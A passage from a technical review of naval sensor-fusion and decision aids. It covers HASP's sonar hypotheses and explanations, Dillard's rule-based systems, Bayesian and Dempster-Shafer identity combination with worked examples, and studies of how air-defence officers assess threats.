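| Poppy | 4.8 | Shaft 2.5, propeller 2.0 | Shaft 4.0 |

Nii and colleagues describe these weights as an informal measure of confidence. The four class weights add up to 26.3, so they are not probabilities, and an officer who read 8.4 as an 84 per cent chance of a Cherry would be badly wrong. Dividing by the total gives Cherry 32 per cent, but that figure is no better founded, because the program never calculated how likely the evidence would be for each class. The weights rank the classes and show roughly how far apart they are.

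An analyst with only the printout could not even work out why Tulip ranks above Poppy. Both sources lend some support to Poppy, while only Source-5 supports Tulip, and weakly. Other rules may account for the order. One of them, for instance, raises Cherry and Iris by 0.3 when a source's harmonics have been stable for a while.

The program also posts what it still needs to a list of open problems. A Cherry's propeller and shaft should each show a particular value of a property that the paper calls "dependency". The shaft has the right value, but the program has not yet observed the propeller's, so it adds an entry noting that a value of 5 would strengthen the case for Cherry. The list also holds Vessel-1's predicted position at the next time step and a report that a Rose-class ship should be in the area. If the program finds a sound that could come from a Rose, it will look for the rest of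 that ship's machinery.

This is a sensible way to direct a search, and it gives a human reader something specific to check. However, the printed list contains a test that would support Cherry but none that would support Iris, the nearest rival, so a good analyst would also ask what an Iris should sound like.

### Detecting a wrong hypothesis

HASP had no formal way to measure how far its hypothesis was from the truth, so its developers gave it two rough warning signs. If the program repeatedly failed to find evidence that its hypothesis predicted, the hypothesis might be wrong. If it kept drawing conclusions with confidence below a set threshold, the analysis was "bogged down".

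Both signs are useful but ambiguous. The missing propeller value might mean that Vessel-1 is not a Cherry, or only that some of its sound is not reaching the hydrophones, which happens often in the ocean. This is presumably why the developers looked for consistent failures rather than reacting to a single one.

An error that happens to fit the evidence would produce neither a run of failed predictions nor low scores. Suppose Source-1 and Source-5 come from two different ships whose frequencies are in the Cherry ratio by coincidence. The program would find the expected ratio and increase the weight for Cherry, and one ship would be missing from the picture. The predicted position might eventually expose the mistake if the ships moved far enough apart for the hydrophone arrays to separate them. In the example, though, the position error is given as 37, and it rises to 41.3 for the position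 predicted at the next time step.

### Why analysts rejected the rule traces

A rule-based program can easily produce an explanation by listing the rules it applied, from the conclusion back to the data. Most expert systems of the time did this, but HASP's developers found that it did not work for their analysts.

Analysts could not use a trace of every inference HASP made, although it was complete and accurate. HASP had to advance its hypotheses about all the ships together, so the reasons for any one conclusion were scattered among steps about other ships. Analysts wanted to see all the reasoning about one ship before moving on to the next, and they had no interest in most of the steps.

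The team therefore wrote another knowledge source just for explanation. It searched the program's history for important events and arranged them in an order that the analysts accepted. For Vessel-1, it printed six short statements. The first combines several widely separated steps, in which a new segment fitted no earlier line and the program therefore created a new line, harmonic set and source. The others cover the ratio and the changes to the weights. A "pending problem" below them explains in plain English that the ship may be a Cherry, what else should be true if it is, and which part of that nobody has observed yet.

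The pending problem is probably the most valuable part for human oversight because analysts can use it to test the conclusion, whereas a list of supporting reasons mostly encourages them to agree.

Any summary depends on someone deciding in advance what is important. If the program makes a mistake in a step that the explanation rules leave out, a reader of the summary will not see it. In the published sample, the summary gives 4.0 as the weight for Source-1 being a Cherry propeller, while the hypothesis printed with it gives 5.5. A later step may have raised the figure, but the summary does not include one. An analyst would have to go back to the full record to investigate the difference.

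### MITRE's tests against two analysts

The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, tested the system between December 1976 and March 1978. It compared the program with two expert sonar analysts in three experiments, whose conclusions Nii and colleagues quote:

| What MITRE tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Detecting and classifying ships, using data derived from real ocean events | Comparable to an expert analyst in a "restricted ocean scene", and not confused by extraneous data |
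| Combining information from several hydrophone arrays, including a scene lasting three hours | As thorough as one analyst and more thorough than the other |
| Extracting the line segments automatically, which people had done for HASP | Descriptions very similar to the analysts', but with significantly more contacts |

The extra contacts were false. ARPA had required the team to use signal-processing software from another contractor, and a later experiment showed that this front end was breaking single broad lines into erratic groups of narrow ones. Some of those fragments then became contacts. The developers added rules that used the existing hypothesis to group related fragments, and this nearly eliminated the problem.

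An officer could easily have misread that result. When a program reports ships that two experts did not, it may be more sensitive than they are or it may be wrong, and an officer cannot tell which from the number of contacts alone. In this case the cause lay at the lowest level of the hypothesis and was not visible in the list of vessels.

The experiments are good evidence that written rules could match skilled people on this task, at least in the conditions tested. They are weaker evidence about how often the program was wrong, because it was compared with only two analysts, who could also have been wrong. Nii and colleagues, who built the system, quote MITRE's verdicts without giving error rates.

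They also estimate that rules could reduce computation by a factor of 100 to 1,000 compared with conventional methods, because knowledge about ships replaces much of the numerical calculation. MITRE found that harder scenes did not require much more computing, and the developers expected the system to keep running faster than real time, which was fast enough for ocean surveillance. The unknown aircraft in the example, however, would reach the ship in the five minutes it takes to collect a single batch of data. At the 1987 workshop, critics were still arguing that blackboard systems were too slow for time-critical work, and some thought them too slow for any use. Others replied that current designs were already fast enough. The participants agreed that the field had no accepted way to measure performance.

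Canada's navy had a use for blackboards closer to the operations room. *Blackboard Architectures for Sonar Data Association* (McArthur, 2002) reviews work at the Defence Research Establishment Atlantic, a government laboratory. The laboratory used blackboards to decide which acoustic signals come from the same ship or submarine, the step that joined Source-1 to Source-5. The work was part of an effort to build semi-automated systems that would help naval command teams assemble the undersea picture, with supporting information from sources other than sonar. An earlier McArthur paper, from 1995, dealt with "unmodelled events", a persistent difficulty for any program that relies on written rules.

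### Asking the user for missing evidence

HASP's developers thought of the human operator as one more resource that a program could use to resolve an ambiguity. In HASP itself, consultation with the operator happened offline, but the developers were building it into later versions. The Naval Ocean Systems Center, the US Navy's laboratory in San Diego, worked out in detail how a program might prompt the operator for help.

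*Representation of Tactical Knowledge Shared by Expert Systems* (Dillard, 1983) describes user-assisted fusion, in which a computer that has confirmed all but one of a rule's conditions, and cannot evaluate the last, prompts a person to judge it. That condition might be a pattern of movement that is obvious to anyone looking at a radar screen but hard to define in code.

One of Dillard's sample rules checks whether a ship changed course to avoid drifting ice. If the ship is below 60 degrees latitude, north or south, the program rules out ice. Otherwise it asks the user whether ice is a likely reason for the turn. The user can type "y" for yes, "n" for no, "x" for "don't know" or "?" to see the ship's track so far, with the time, position and course of each report. Another sample rule has the program ask whether a contact seems to be hugging the coast of a neutral country, unless the contact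 is far from land.

This is a good division of work. The program asks a narrow question that a person can answer, and offers the evidence needed to answer it. But the defaults in the code matter a great deal:

| User's reply | Drift-ice rule | Neutral-coast rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Records ice as the reason for the turn | Records that the contact is hugging the coast |
| No | Ice does not explain the turn | The contact is not hugging the coast |
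| Don't know | Same as no | Same as no |
| User has switched questions off | Same as no | Same as no |

"Don't know" therefore has the same effect as "no", which could count against an innocent ship. An earlier report, *New Methodologies for Automated Data Fusion Processing* (Dillard, 1978), includes the sample rule that a ship that manoeuvres is probably not a merchant. If a program used both rules, an officer who answered "don't know" about the ice would leave the turn as evidence that the ship was not a merchant. It would be safer to keep "unknown" as a separate value and give the turn less weight.

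The rules also make a mistaken "yes" more likely to last than a mistaken "no". After a "no", the program stores nothing, so the question can come up again, but after a "yes" it stores ice avoidance as a fact about the report and does not ask again. The stored fact has the same form as any other, with no note that it came from a person's judgement, so a later officer would have trouble tracing the mistake.

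Another limit is that the program waits up to four minutes for an answer after showing extra data. That is reasonable for a ship near the ice, but it would use up most of the warning time for the unknown aircraft. Dillard expected that each user would need a way to turn the feature off, and that programs would need it less as they became better at calculating geometry.

To save computing, the same design stores free-form comments in a separate memory that only human queries can reach, so the fusion rules cannot use them. One of Dillard's examples is a comment that the identities of two Soviet ships, Barsuk and Kobchik, "may be reversed". A display would hide such a track swap by showing both labels without any sign of doubt. An officer who searched the comments would have evidence that the software had not used, which is valuable for an independent check.

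### One best hypothesis or several

The current best hypothesis preserves only some of the uncertainty. It lists four possible classes for Vessel-1, so an analyst can see that Iris is a serious possibility. It does not show a complete alternative in which Source-1 and Source-5 belong to different ships. The analyst sees one vessel and a weight of 0.5 in the record of the match.

The choice between one ship and two affects everything above it. Source-1 alone points to Cherry or Poppy. Iris and Tulip are linked to the new source, so if that source belongs to another ship, so does the evidence for those two classes. Uncertainty about the match therefore matters more than uncertainty about the class, but the list of four weights draws attention to the class.

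Multiple hypothesis tracking would keep both arrangements, but the number of hypotheses would grow quickly. Analysts also work with a single situation board, and they found even one program's reasoning hard to follow when it jumped between ships.

Blackboards can explore several hypotheses in parallel, which participants at the 1987 workshop listed as one of the architecture's strengths. The best display for a watch officer probably shows one main picture, with an alternative wherever a match is weak and the answer would change a decision. A label such as "One Cherry, or possibly two ships" takes up little room on a screen, and an officer who reads it knows to watch for any sign that the two sounds are moving apart.

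Dillard's 1978 report suggests another way to keep disagreement visible. A program could score "merchant" and "not a merchant" separately instead of subtracting one from the other. A contact with strong evidence on both sides would then look different from one with little evidence either way. A single score could place both in the middle, even though the contact with conflicting evidence may be using deception and probably deserves a closer look.

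### Readable rules and their limits

Written rules are attractive mainly because people can read and change them. Dillard argued that users are unlikely to accept a conclusion whose logic they do not understand, and that they must be able to correct the system easily when an opponent changes its equipment or procedures. Each rule is small enough to understand and correct. For example, one of the 1983 rules labels any intelligence-gathering ship hostile because of its type. Anyone who reads the rule can see that it confuses what a ship is with how it should be treated, and can quickly delete it.

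Under one rule in the 1978 report, a new contact cannot be a particular known ship if that ship could not have covered the distance in time. When a ship's exact class is unknown, the 1983 rules set its maximum speed at 35 knots for a destroyer, 30 for most other types, including frigates, and 40 for a ship of unknown type. Suppose a crew lost contact with a frigate two hours ago, and a new contact appears 64 nautical miles from its last known position. The frigate would have needed to average 32 knots, so a program that combined these rules would conclude that the contact is a different ship. Yet some frigates can reach 32 knots, and an error of a few miles in either position would be enough to reverse the answer. With less information about the ship, the program would have kept the match, because the limit for a ship of unknown type is 40 knots.

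Rules that look sensible individually can also interact badly. Dillard lists four signs that a ship is probably not a merchant: it dodges known sensors, it follows bad weather, it changes course when a radar switches on, or it manoeuvres. A single turn might satisfy all four, and a program that counted each would treat one event as four pieces of evidence. Dillard recommends counting only the strongest sign when the interpretations may overlap. Dillard also advises against letting any single observation settle a ship's identity, since an opponent may have staged it or an operator may have made a mistake.

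Dillard thought that the greatest problem with rule-based systems, or any automated system, was probably the endless variety of unusual situations. A person can often make sense of an odd situation but cannot foresee it in time to write a rule for it. SIAP's false contacts fit this description. The developers wrote a few extra rules to fix the fault, but only after the test had exposed it.

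## Combining uncertain evidence about identity

HASP's weights ranked the possible classes of Vessel-1, but a weight of 8.4 had no defined meaning. Software that proposes allegiance labels needs figures with a fixed meaning, because it combines sources that work in different ways and sometimes disagree. Designers have mostly chosen between Bayes' rule, which works with probabilities, and Dempster-Shafer theory, which also lets a source support a group of answers without choosing among them. Dempster originated the theory in 1967 and Shafer formalised it in 1976. Naval researchers took it up early. Dillard's *Computing Confidences in Tactical Rule-Based Systems by Using Dempster-Shafer Theory* (1983) applied it to rule-based programs.

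Suppose the destroyer's crew has three pieces of evidence about the unknown aircraft's allegiance. The ESM receivers have picked up a type of radar that hostile and neutral operators use but friendly forces rarely do. The flight path looks like a civil aircraft's. According to an intelligence report, a hostile aircraft is in the area.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule starts from a prior, which is the probability of each answer before the evidence arrives. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of getting that evidence if the answer were true. For an allegiance a and evidence E:

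P(a | E) = P(E | a) × P(a) / P(E)

P(E) is the sum of P(E | a) × P(a) over all possible allegiances, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. With several pieces of evidence, you can multiply their likelihoods if the sources are conditionally independent. Sources are conditionally independent if, once you know the allegiance, one source's output doesn't help you predict another's.

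Here are illustrative likelihoods for the three pieces of evidence. Only the ratios within a row matter, so the largest entry in each row is 1:

| Evidence | Friend | Neutral | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emitter type | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Flight path | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Intelligence report | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Product | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

If the three allegiances were equally likely beforehand, the aircraft is hostile with probability 0.52, neutral with 0.42 and friendly with 0.06.

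Bayes' rule needs a prior, so a crew with no idea what to expect must still enter numbers. Equal probabilities are the usual choice, but a crew that knew the traffic was one third friendly, one third neutral and one third hostile would enter the same numbers. Hammond (2017) makes this objection to Bayesian methods in *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, a report for Australia's defence science agency. The resulting probabilities also hide conflict between sources, as a single "merchant" score does.

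### Dempster-Shafer theory

In Dempster-Shafer theory, each source has a total mass of 1, divided among sets of possible answers. For the emitter type, 0.7 goes to "hostile or neutral" and 0.3 to "unknown", the set of all three allegiances. For the flight path, 0.5 goes to "neutral" and 0.5 to "unknown". For the intelligence report, 0.6 goes to "hostile" and 0.4 to "unknown".

Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying every mass from one with every mass from the other. Each product goes to whatever the two sets have in common:

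m(A) = [Σ m₁(B) × m₂(C), over all B and C whose overlap is exactly A] / (1 − K)

K is the conflict, the sum of the products for which B and C have nothing in common. The rule discards that mass and scales up the rest so that the total is 1 again.

The emitter type and the flight path do not conflict. Together they put 0.50 on neutral, 0.35 on "hostile or neutral" and 0.15 on unknown. Adding the intelligence report gives six products:

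| Mass so far | Report: hostile, 0.6 | Report: unknown, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, 0.50 | Conflict, 0.30 | Neutral, 0.20 |
| Hostile or neutral, 0.35 | Hostile, 0.21 | Hostile or neutral, 0.14 |
| Unknown, 0.15 | Hostile, 0.09 | Unknown, 0.06 |

K is 0.30, so the rule divides each remaining mass by 1 − K, or 0.70. The mass for hostile becomes (0.21 + 0.09) / 0.70, or 0.43. The other masses become 0.29 for neutral, 0.20 for "hostile or neutral" and 0.09 for unknown.

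The belief in an answer is the mass that supports it outright. Its plausibility also includes the mass that allows it. Hostile has a belief of 0.43 and a plausibility of 0.71, and the gap measures what the crew does not know. Friend has a belief of zero and a plausibility of 0.09, because no source supports it but none completely rules it out.

A belief of 0.43 is therefore not a 43 per cent chance. To get a probability for a decision, designers often use the pignistic transformation, which divides the mass on each set equally among its members. Here it gives hostile a probability of 0.43 + 0.20/2 + 0.09/3, or 0.56. The transformation is convenient, but the equal split brings back much the same assumption that the theory was meant to avoid. The same evidence can appear on a screen as 0.43, 0.52, 0.56 or 0.71, so an officer needs to know which measure the screen shows.

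### Counting one report twice

*Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure* (2026) describes Dempster's rule as a tool for combining sources that are distinct and reliable. At sea, sources can lack either property without anyone noticing.

Suppose the intelligence report reaches the destroyer over two links, and the software treats the copies as two sources. Their two masses of 0.6 on hostile combine to 0.84, leaving 0.16 on unknown. With these figures in the same table, the conflict rises to 0.42, belief in hostile rises from 0.43 to 0.72, and the plausibility of neutral falls from 0.57 to 0.28, although nobody has observed anything new. A third copy would raise belief in hostile to 0.88.

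Bayes' rule has the same weakness. Entering the report's row of likelihoods twice raises the probability of hostile from 0.52 to 0.73. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) marks as "WRONG!" the formula that multiplies other people's beliefs as if they were independent, a mistake known in the field as data incest.

Exact copies are easy to remove because software can number each report and discard repeats. A copy hidden inside another ship's track, as in the earlier example of the 042 bearing, is harder to remove. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) explains the exact remedy, which is to keep the pedigree of every piece of information that two units exchange, work out what they already had in common and remove it before combining. This is straightforward when information can travel between two units by only one route,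 or when every unit talks directly to every other, but real groups of ships are not always connected in either of these ways.

An officer can do a rougher version of the same check if the display lists the source of each piece of evidence and when someone first observed it. The total belief alone does not help, because a value of 0.72 could rest on three sources or four.

### Old intelligence

Neither formula accounts for the age of evidence, so an intelligence report from six hours ago counts as much as one from six minutes ago unless someone reduces its weight. In Dempster-Shafer theory, the standard way to do this is discounting, which moves some of a source's mass to "unknown".

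If the crew trusts the old report only half as much, the report's mass on hostile drops to 0.3 and the remaining 0.7 goes to unknown. Belief in hostile then falls to 0.18 and belief in neutral rises to 0.41, which puts neutral ahead. The two are level when the report's mass on hostile is 0.5, not far below the original 0.6, so modest doubt about the report because of its age is enough to change the leading answer. The theory has no rule for how large that doubt should be. The problem is worse when intelligence arrives late over a slow link and the software dates it by time of arrival, because an old report then appears to be the newest evidence.

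Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, deal with ageing evidence differently. Their program measures the distance between old and new evidence about an aircraft's intent. It combines the two while the distance is small, but discards the old evidence when the distance passes a threshold. In a case study using synthetic data on eight kinds of aircraft and missile, the whole method judged intent correctly 93 per cent of the time and type 88 per cent. Discarding old evidence makes sense for intent, which can change in seconds. It would be a poor choice for type, which does not change, so a sudden contradiction more likely means that the tracker has swapped two tracks.

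### When sources contradict each other

Lotfi Zadeh made the best-known criticism of Dempster's rule by constructing a case in which it gives an answer that hardly anyone would accept. In a naval version, one source assigns 0.9 to friend and 0.1 to neutral, and another assigns 0.9 to hostile and 0.1 to neutral. Neutral is the only identity that both sources support, with a product of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the other 0.99 is conflict. The rule discards the conflict and divides 0.01 by the remaining 0.01, which gives neutral a belief of 1 even though each source assigned it only 0.1.

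If each source put 0.001 on neutral instead of 0.1, the answer would still be 1. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes this insensitivity to the inputs as more surprising than the original example, and hard to accept in a practical system.

Defenders of the rule reply that the inputs are at fault. A source that puts nothing on hostile or unknown has ruled hostile out completely. If one source has really excluded hostile and the other has really excluded friend, neutral is all that is left. Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the same zeros. No real sensor deserves that much trust, so designers should discount each source a little and look at K before using the result. The effect of discounting is large:

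| Share of each source's mass moved to unknown | Friend | Neutral | Hostile | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 per cent | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.003 |
| 10 per cent | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* accepts that a designer should check the conflict, but objects that no theory settles in advance how much conflict is too much. It also argues that discounting does not fix the rule if the conflict stays high. Haenni, another defender of the rule, reworked Zadeh's example with answers that can be true together. *DSmT*, a paper that promotes a rival theory, replies that this is a different problem, because Zadeh's answers exclude one another. The identities friend, neutral and hostile also exclude one another, as in Zadeh's example.

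The defenders seem right about the cause, and the table shows that a little doubt is enough to remove the absurd certainty. But the critics have a point about practice, because raising the doubt from 1 to 10 per cent moves neutral from first to last among the three allegiances, and few navies will know which figure is right for a particular sensor on a particular day.

Other rules keep the conflict visible. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares several on Zadeh's numbers. Yager's rule assigns all of the conflict, 0.99, to "unknown". This keeps the disagreement in the result, but Bhutia and colleagues complain that it leaves a crew with little to act on. Dubois and Prade's rule assigns 0.81 to "friend or hostile", which at least shows which identities are in dispute. Philippe Smets preferred to leave the conflict unredistributed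 and allow that the true identity may not be among those listed.

Smets's suggestion fits the operations room well. If one track contains both a friendly IFF reply and a hostile emitter, a likely explanation is that they came from two aircraft and the software joined them wrongly. No combination rule, however good, can reach that conclusion when the only options are friend, neutral and hostile. A high K is therefore most useful as a prompt to check the association. Research on better rules continues, and *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026) still treats high conflict as an unsolved problem.

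### NATO's standard and the choice of prior

NATO chose Bayes. *STANAG 4162* (2009) sets out its Identification Data Combining Process, and Bodenmüller (2018), in *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, explains how the aerospace company Airbus applied it in naval systems:

1. The software assigns a source's output to a track.
2. It looks up how likely that output would be for each kind of object the source can distinguish.
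3. It converts these likelihoods into common classes, such as enemy military or non-aligned civil.
4. It compares the sources and alerts the operator to contradictions, for instance when one source makes a class very likely and another makes it very unlikely.
5. It multiplies the likelihoods together and applies a prior, the "force mix ratio", which describes what traffic to expect in the area.
6. It weighs the results by a table of losses, which sets out how bad each mistake would be, and proposes the label with the lowest expected loss.

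The conflict check in step 4 would catch Zadeh's case, but it would miss a duplicated report because two copies agree perfectly. The 2009 edition has a chapter on options for dependent sources, so its drafters knew of the problem.

Prior and losses can matter as much as the evidence. Take the likelihoods from the start of this section and some invented losses. Wrongly labelling an aircraft hostile costs 10, labelling a hostile aircraft neutral costs 8, and "suspect" costs 3 whatever the aircraft turns out to be:

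| Expected traffic: friend, neutral, hostile | Probability of hostile | Proposed label | If the report counts twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.52 | Suspect | 0.73, hostile |
| Busy airway: 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.13 | Neutral | 0.28, neutral |
| Open fighting: 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.77 | Hostile | 0.89, hostile |

The aircraft and the evidence are the same in every row. Someone chose the prior, possibly ashore and days earlier, and an officer who sees only "hostile" cannot tell that the result came mostly from that choice. A report can also be counted twice even when only one copy arrives, if the staff raised the prior for hostile because of it and the software later enters it as evidence.

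Bodenmüller describes separate loss tables for different alert states and for a contact that enters the ship's self-defence zone. A change in alert state can therefore change an aircraft's label from suspect to hostile, even if the evidence about the aircraft is the same. That may be the right policy, but the display should make the reason for the change clear.

Stroscher and Schneider (2000), in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, are less concerned about priors. They helped develop the standard, and their prototype for a German air-control centre ran on simulated and live data. Their feasibility study found no problem with imprecise priors as long as the sources contributed some information. This is believable when at least one source is strong. If a coded IFF reply were 1,000 times as likely from a friend as from anyone else, it would raise the probability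 of friend above 0.9 in all three rows of the table. Priors matter most for contacts with only weak evidence, which are the ones a crew is likely to argue about.

Work on the prototype also showed that live data behaves differently from what specifications suggest, and that only intensive testing can set the parameters. Neither account gives error rates. Bodenmüller says the results are restricted but matched operators' expectations. This match is limited evidence of accuracy, because the software and the operators would also agree if both relied on the same wrong assumptions about local traffic.

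The standard probably helps oversight most through the data that ships exchange. Tactical data links usually carry only the final label, but Bodenmüller recommends exchanging the likelihoods for each source before they are converted into an allegiance. The receiving crew can then apply its own prior and check whether it already has the same evidence. The Airbus system also compares a ship's AIS broadcast with stored records, because AIS is easy to fake. If the two disagree, the operator can exclude the broadcast or mark the ship as a spoofer before the system combines the bad evidence with the rest.

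### Bayesian networks

Working out what a group of contacts is doing, or what one of them might do next, involves many quantities that affect each other. A Bayesian network represents each quantity as a node, with an arrow from one node to another wherever the first directly influences the second. Each node has a table of probabilities for its possible values, given every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

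Hammond works through a network with three nodes: whether a contact is capable of doing harm, whether it has hostile intent, and whether it is a threat. Capability has a probability of 0.9. Intent depends on capability, and is 0.7 for a capable contact and 0.2 otherwise. Threat depends on both. Its probability is 1 if both are present, 0.1 with capability alone, 0.2 with intent alone and 0 with neither. Adding up the cases gives:

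P(threat) = 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0 = 0.661

The network can also show the crew what is worth finding out. If they established that the contact had hostile intent, the probability of a threat would rise from 0.661 to 0.98, and if they ruled hostile intent out, it would fall to 0.08. Nearly all of the uncertainty about the threat is therefore uncertainty about intent, which a display showing only the 0.661 would not reveal.

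Networks can also avoid double counting, if the designer knows about the dependence. The intelligence report becomes one node, with an arrow to each of the two messages that carry it. Once the first message has established what the report contains, the second adds nothing, and the probability of hostile stays at 0.52. Without the report node, the probability would rise to 0.73, as before.

Someone has to fill in the tables, though, and they grow quickly. A node with two yes-or-no influences needs four rows, and one with ten needs 1,024. Computing time is another limit. Maurer, Schirmer and colleagues, in *Sensor Fusion Architectures for Ballistic Missile Defense*, thought that full networks might be too slow for a missile engagement, so they combined the outputs of several small networks running in parallel.

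Hammond prefers an evidential network, which passes Dempster-Shafer masses along its links instead of probabilities. An expert who is "between 70 and 90 per cent" confident that one event will follow another can enter that range as 0.7 for, 0.1 against and 0.2 undecided. Hammond expects more realistic results because the method represents ignorance, but concedes that the mathematics is considerably more complex. This argument rests on what the theory can express and does not show that crews would make better decisions with it.

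### What Canadian crews needed

*Data fusion of multiple-sensors attribute information for target-identity estimation* (Simard, Couture and Bossé, 1996) describes a Dempster-Shafer program for the sensors on Canada's Halifax-class patrol frigates. The program could combine information from radar, ESM, IFF and the operator who intercepts communications. Before the navy adopted anything like it, researchers on a later fusion project, COMDAT, examined how crews recognised and identified contacts and where such an algorithm might help.

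Matthews, Rehak and McFadden (2007) summarise the findings in *Final Report on Human Factors Research Conducted under the COMDAT Technology Demonstrator*. The analysts interviewed naval experts, described step by step how the team handled air and surface contacts, and looked for points where the algorithm would improve the process. They found essentially none for single contacts, which Matthews and colleagues call somewhat surprising.

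Crews mostly weighed evidence that the algorithm never received. They relied on context and on how a contact behaved, and they had to decide which radar track an ESM intercept belonged to. The difficult parts for them were interpreting context and matching intercepts to tracks. In the example of the unknown aircraft, the hard part is deciding that the emitter belongs to this aircraft and that the flight path should be assigned 0.5. Dempster's rule only does the arithmetic that follows. According to Matthews and colleagues, the algorithm would have to reason about relationships among contacts and have access to information that does not come from sensors to be useful.

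This finding comes from interviews and task analysis, so nobody measured whether crews did better or worse with the algorithm, and it concerns only the version planned for that project. The analysts thought the algorithm might be useful when contacts arrive quickly or the crew's attention is elsewhere, and they devised twelve air and twelve surface situations in which fusion or the algorithm might help. Using it in such conditions seems sensible, since a tired team can overlook evidence that software would include. But a team too busy to combine the evidence itself would also fail to notice if the software counted a report twice.

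## Judging whether a contact is a threat

The Canadian crews relied on context and behaviour to identify contacts. Both matter even more when a crew judges how dangerous a contact is, because an allegiance label is not enough to judge the danger. When dozens of contacts are on the screen, someone has to decide which to deal with first.

After the Vincennes shootdown and the attack on the Stark, the US Navy built a prototype decision aid that, among other things, ranked aircraft by threat. Experienced personnel found its ranking method too simple, so Navy researchers studied how people judge threats. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarises the results. The participants averaged three and a half years' experience at sea in air defence roles, on ships with the Aegis combat system.

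### The cues people use

The researchers found 18 cues that people use to rate an aircraft, though participants typically used only 6 to 13 of them at a time. Six mattered most. The table lists them in order of importance, with illustrative values for an airliner:

| Cue | What an airliner might show |
|---|---|
| Origin | A country with regular flights on this route |
| IFF mode | A civil reply |
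| Intelligence report | No warning about this area |
| Altitude | 30,000 feet |
| Nearness to an airlane | Inside a published air route |
| Radar signature, from ESM | A weather radar |

Participants seemed to read these cues in groups: origin and IFF, then intelligence, altitude and airlane, and finally the radar signature. The less important cues include speed, course, recent manoeuvres and how close the aircraft will pass to the ship.

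The researchers calculated each cue's weight from how often people used it and how early they looked at it. The weights therefore measure how much attention a cue gets, not how well it separates attackers from harmless aircraft. Origin has the highest weight, for example, yet an airliner and a fighter may come from the same country.

### Templates and surprises

Participants began by guessing the type of aircraft. Each type had its own template, consisting of the cues to check, the values to expect and a baseline threat rating. Participants who thought the aircraft was an airliner checked different, though overlapping, cues from those who thought it was a tactical military aircraft.

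Liebhaber and Feher built a model of the process:

1. The person picks a template for the type of aircraft.
2. The person reads the six critical cues and compares each with the template, for instance an altitude of 10,000 feet with an expected 20,000.
3. Each surprise lowers the fit between aircraft and template by the weight of that cue. The person may also think of a reason for the mismatch.
4. The person moves the threat rating up or down according to the value observed. For an aircraft near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 and a speed of 500 knots adds 1.8, on a scale from 1 to 7.
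5. If nothing was surprising, the person stops after six cues. Otherwise the person reads the template's other cues until the fit is back to 100 per cent or no cues remain. Expected values raise the fit and further surprises lower it.

Suppose the unknown aircraft matches an airliner template on the first five cues, but the ESM receivers report a military radar. If that cue has a weight of 8 points, the fit drops from 100 to 92 and the officer keeps reading cues. If a speed of 480 knots, which is normal for an airliner, restores 5 points and a steady course restores 3, the fit returns to 100. The officer then stops reading, even though the military radar is still unexplained.

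Speed can also raise the rating. If the speed adjustment rises evenly between the two published values, 480 knots adds about 1.7 to the aircraft's rating. An airliner with an ordinary radar could fly at the same speed without this addition, because speed is not one of the six critical cues and nothing surprising would have led the officer to check it. However, participants who examined more cues did not give higher ratings overall.

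Participants gave lower threat ratings to aircraft that fitted their template better. This makes sense for an airliner, but a perfect fit to the template for an attack aircraft should not reassure anyone. The model relies on the baseline rating to handle that case, so a wrong template can distort the result before the officer reads any cues. The baseline rating plays much the same role as the prior in Bayes' rule. Liebhaber and Feher did not study how people form or choose templates, which is a large gap because the final rating depends so much on that choice.

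### Explaining surprises away

Participants showed no sign of switching templates when data conflicted with the one they had chosen, and instead fitted the conflicting data into it. In about 36 per cent of the cases with unexpected data, they gave an explanation. Sometimes they attributed the data to another cause, such as a faulty transponder for a missing IFF reply. At other times they inferred what the aircraft was trying to do, such as a descending airliner preparing to land.

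Each of these reasons may be sensible, since transponders do fail and airliners do leave their lanes to avoid storms. But explaining several surprises separately is dangerous. Suppose one aircraft in a hundred on this route is hostile, and each of three surprises is three times as likely from a hostile aircraft as from an airliner. One surprise raises the probability that the aircraft is hostile from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent, which is easy to dismiss. If the surprises are independent, all three together raise it to about 21 per cent.

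Participants would have had difficulty noticing this, because individual cues influenced them more than the overall pattern did. A conflict in just one of the six critical cues was likely to change their rating. Someone who works this way could overreact to one prominent surprise and underreact to several minor ones. The habit resembles the behavior of a tracker that commits to the nearest match and then tests new reports only against that match. Liebhaber and Feher proposed displaying the evidence for and against each rating, partly to counter this habit.

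The studies do not show how often officers were wrong to keep the template. An officer who switched templates at every odd reading would probably do worse, since most odd readings have an innocent cause.

### Agreement with experts and accuracy

The researchers turned their model into a rule-based algorithm and ran it on data from an earlier experiment with 17 experienced participants. The algorithm's ratings correlated with the participants' at r = .708, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The p value was .022, so unrelated ratings would show a correlation this strong only about 2 per cent of the time. The algorithm's ratings also fell within the range of variation among the experts.

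This correlation is fairly strong, but judging by r and p, it comes from only about ten tracks. With so few, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.93. Squaring .708 gives .50, so the algorithm accounted for about half the variation in the experts' ratings. Correlation also doesn't measure whether ratings are too high or too low overall, so an algorithm that rated every aircraft two points too high would score just as well. The test was also not fully independent, because the experts' ratings and the order of importance of the cues came from the same study.

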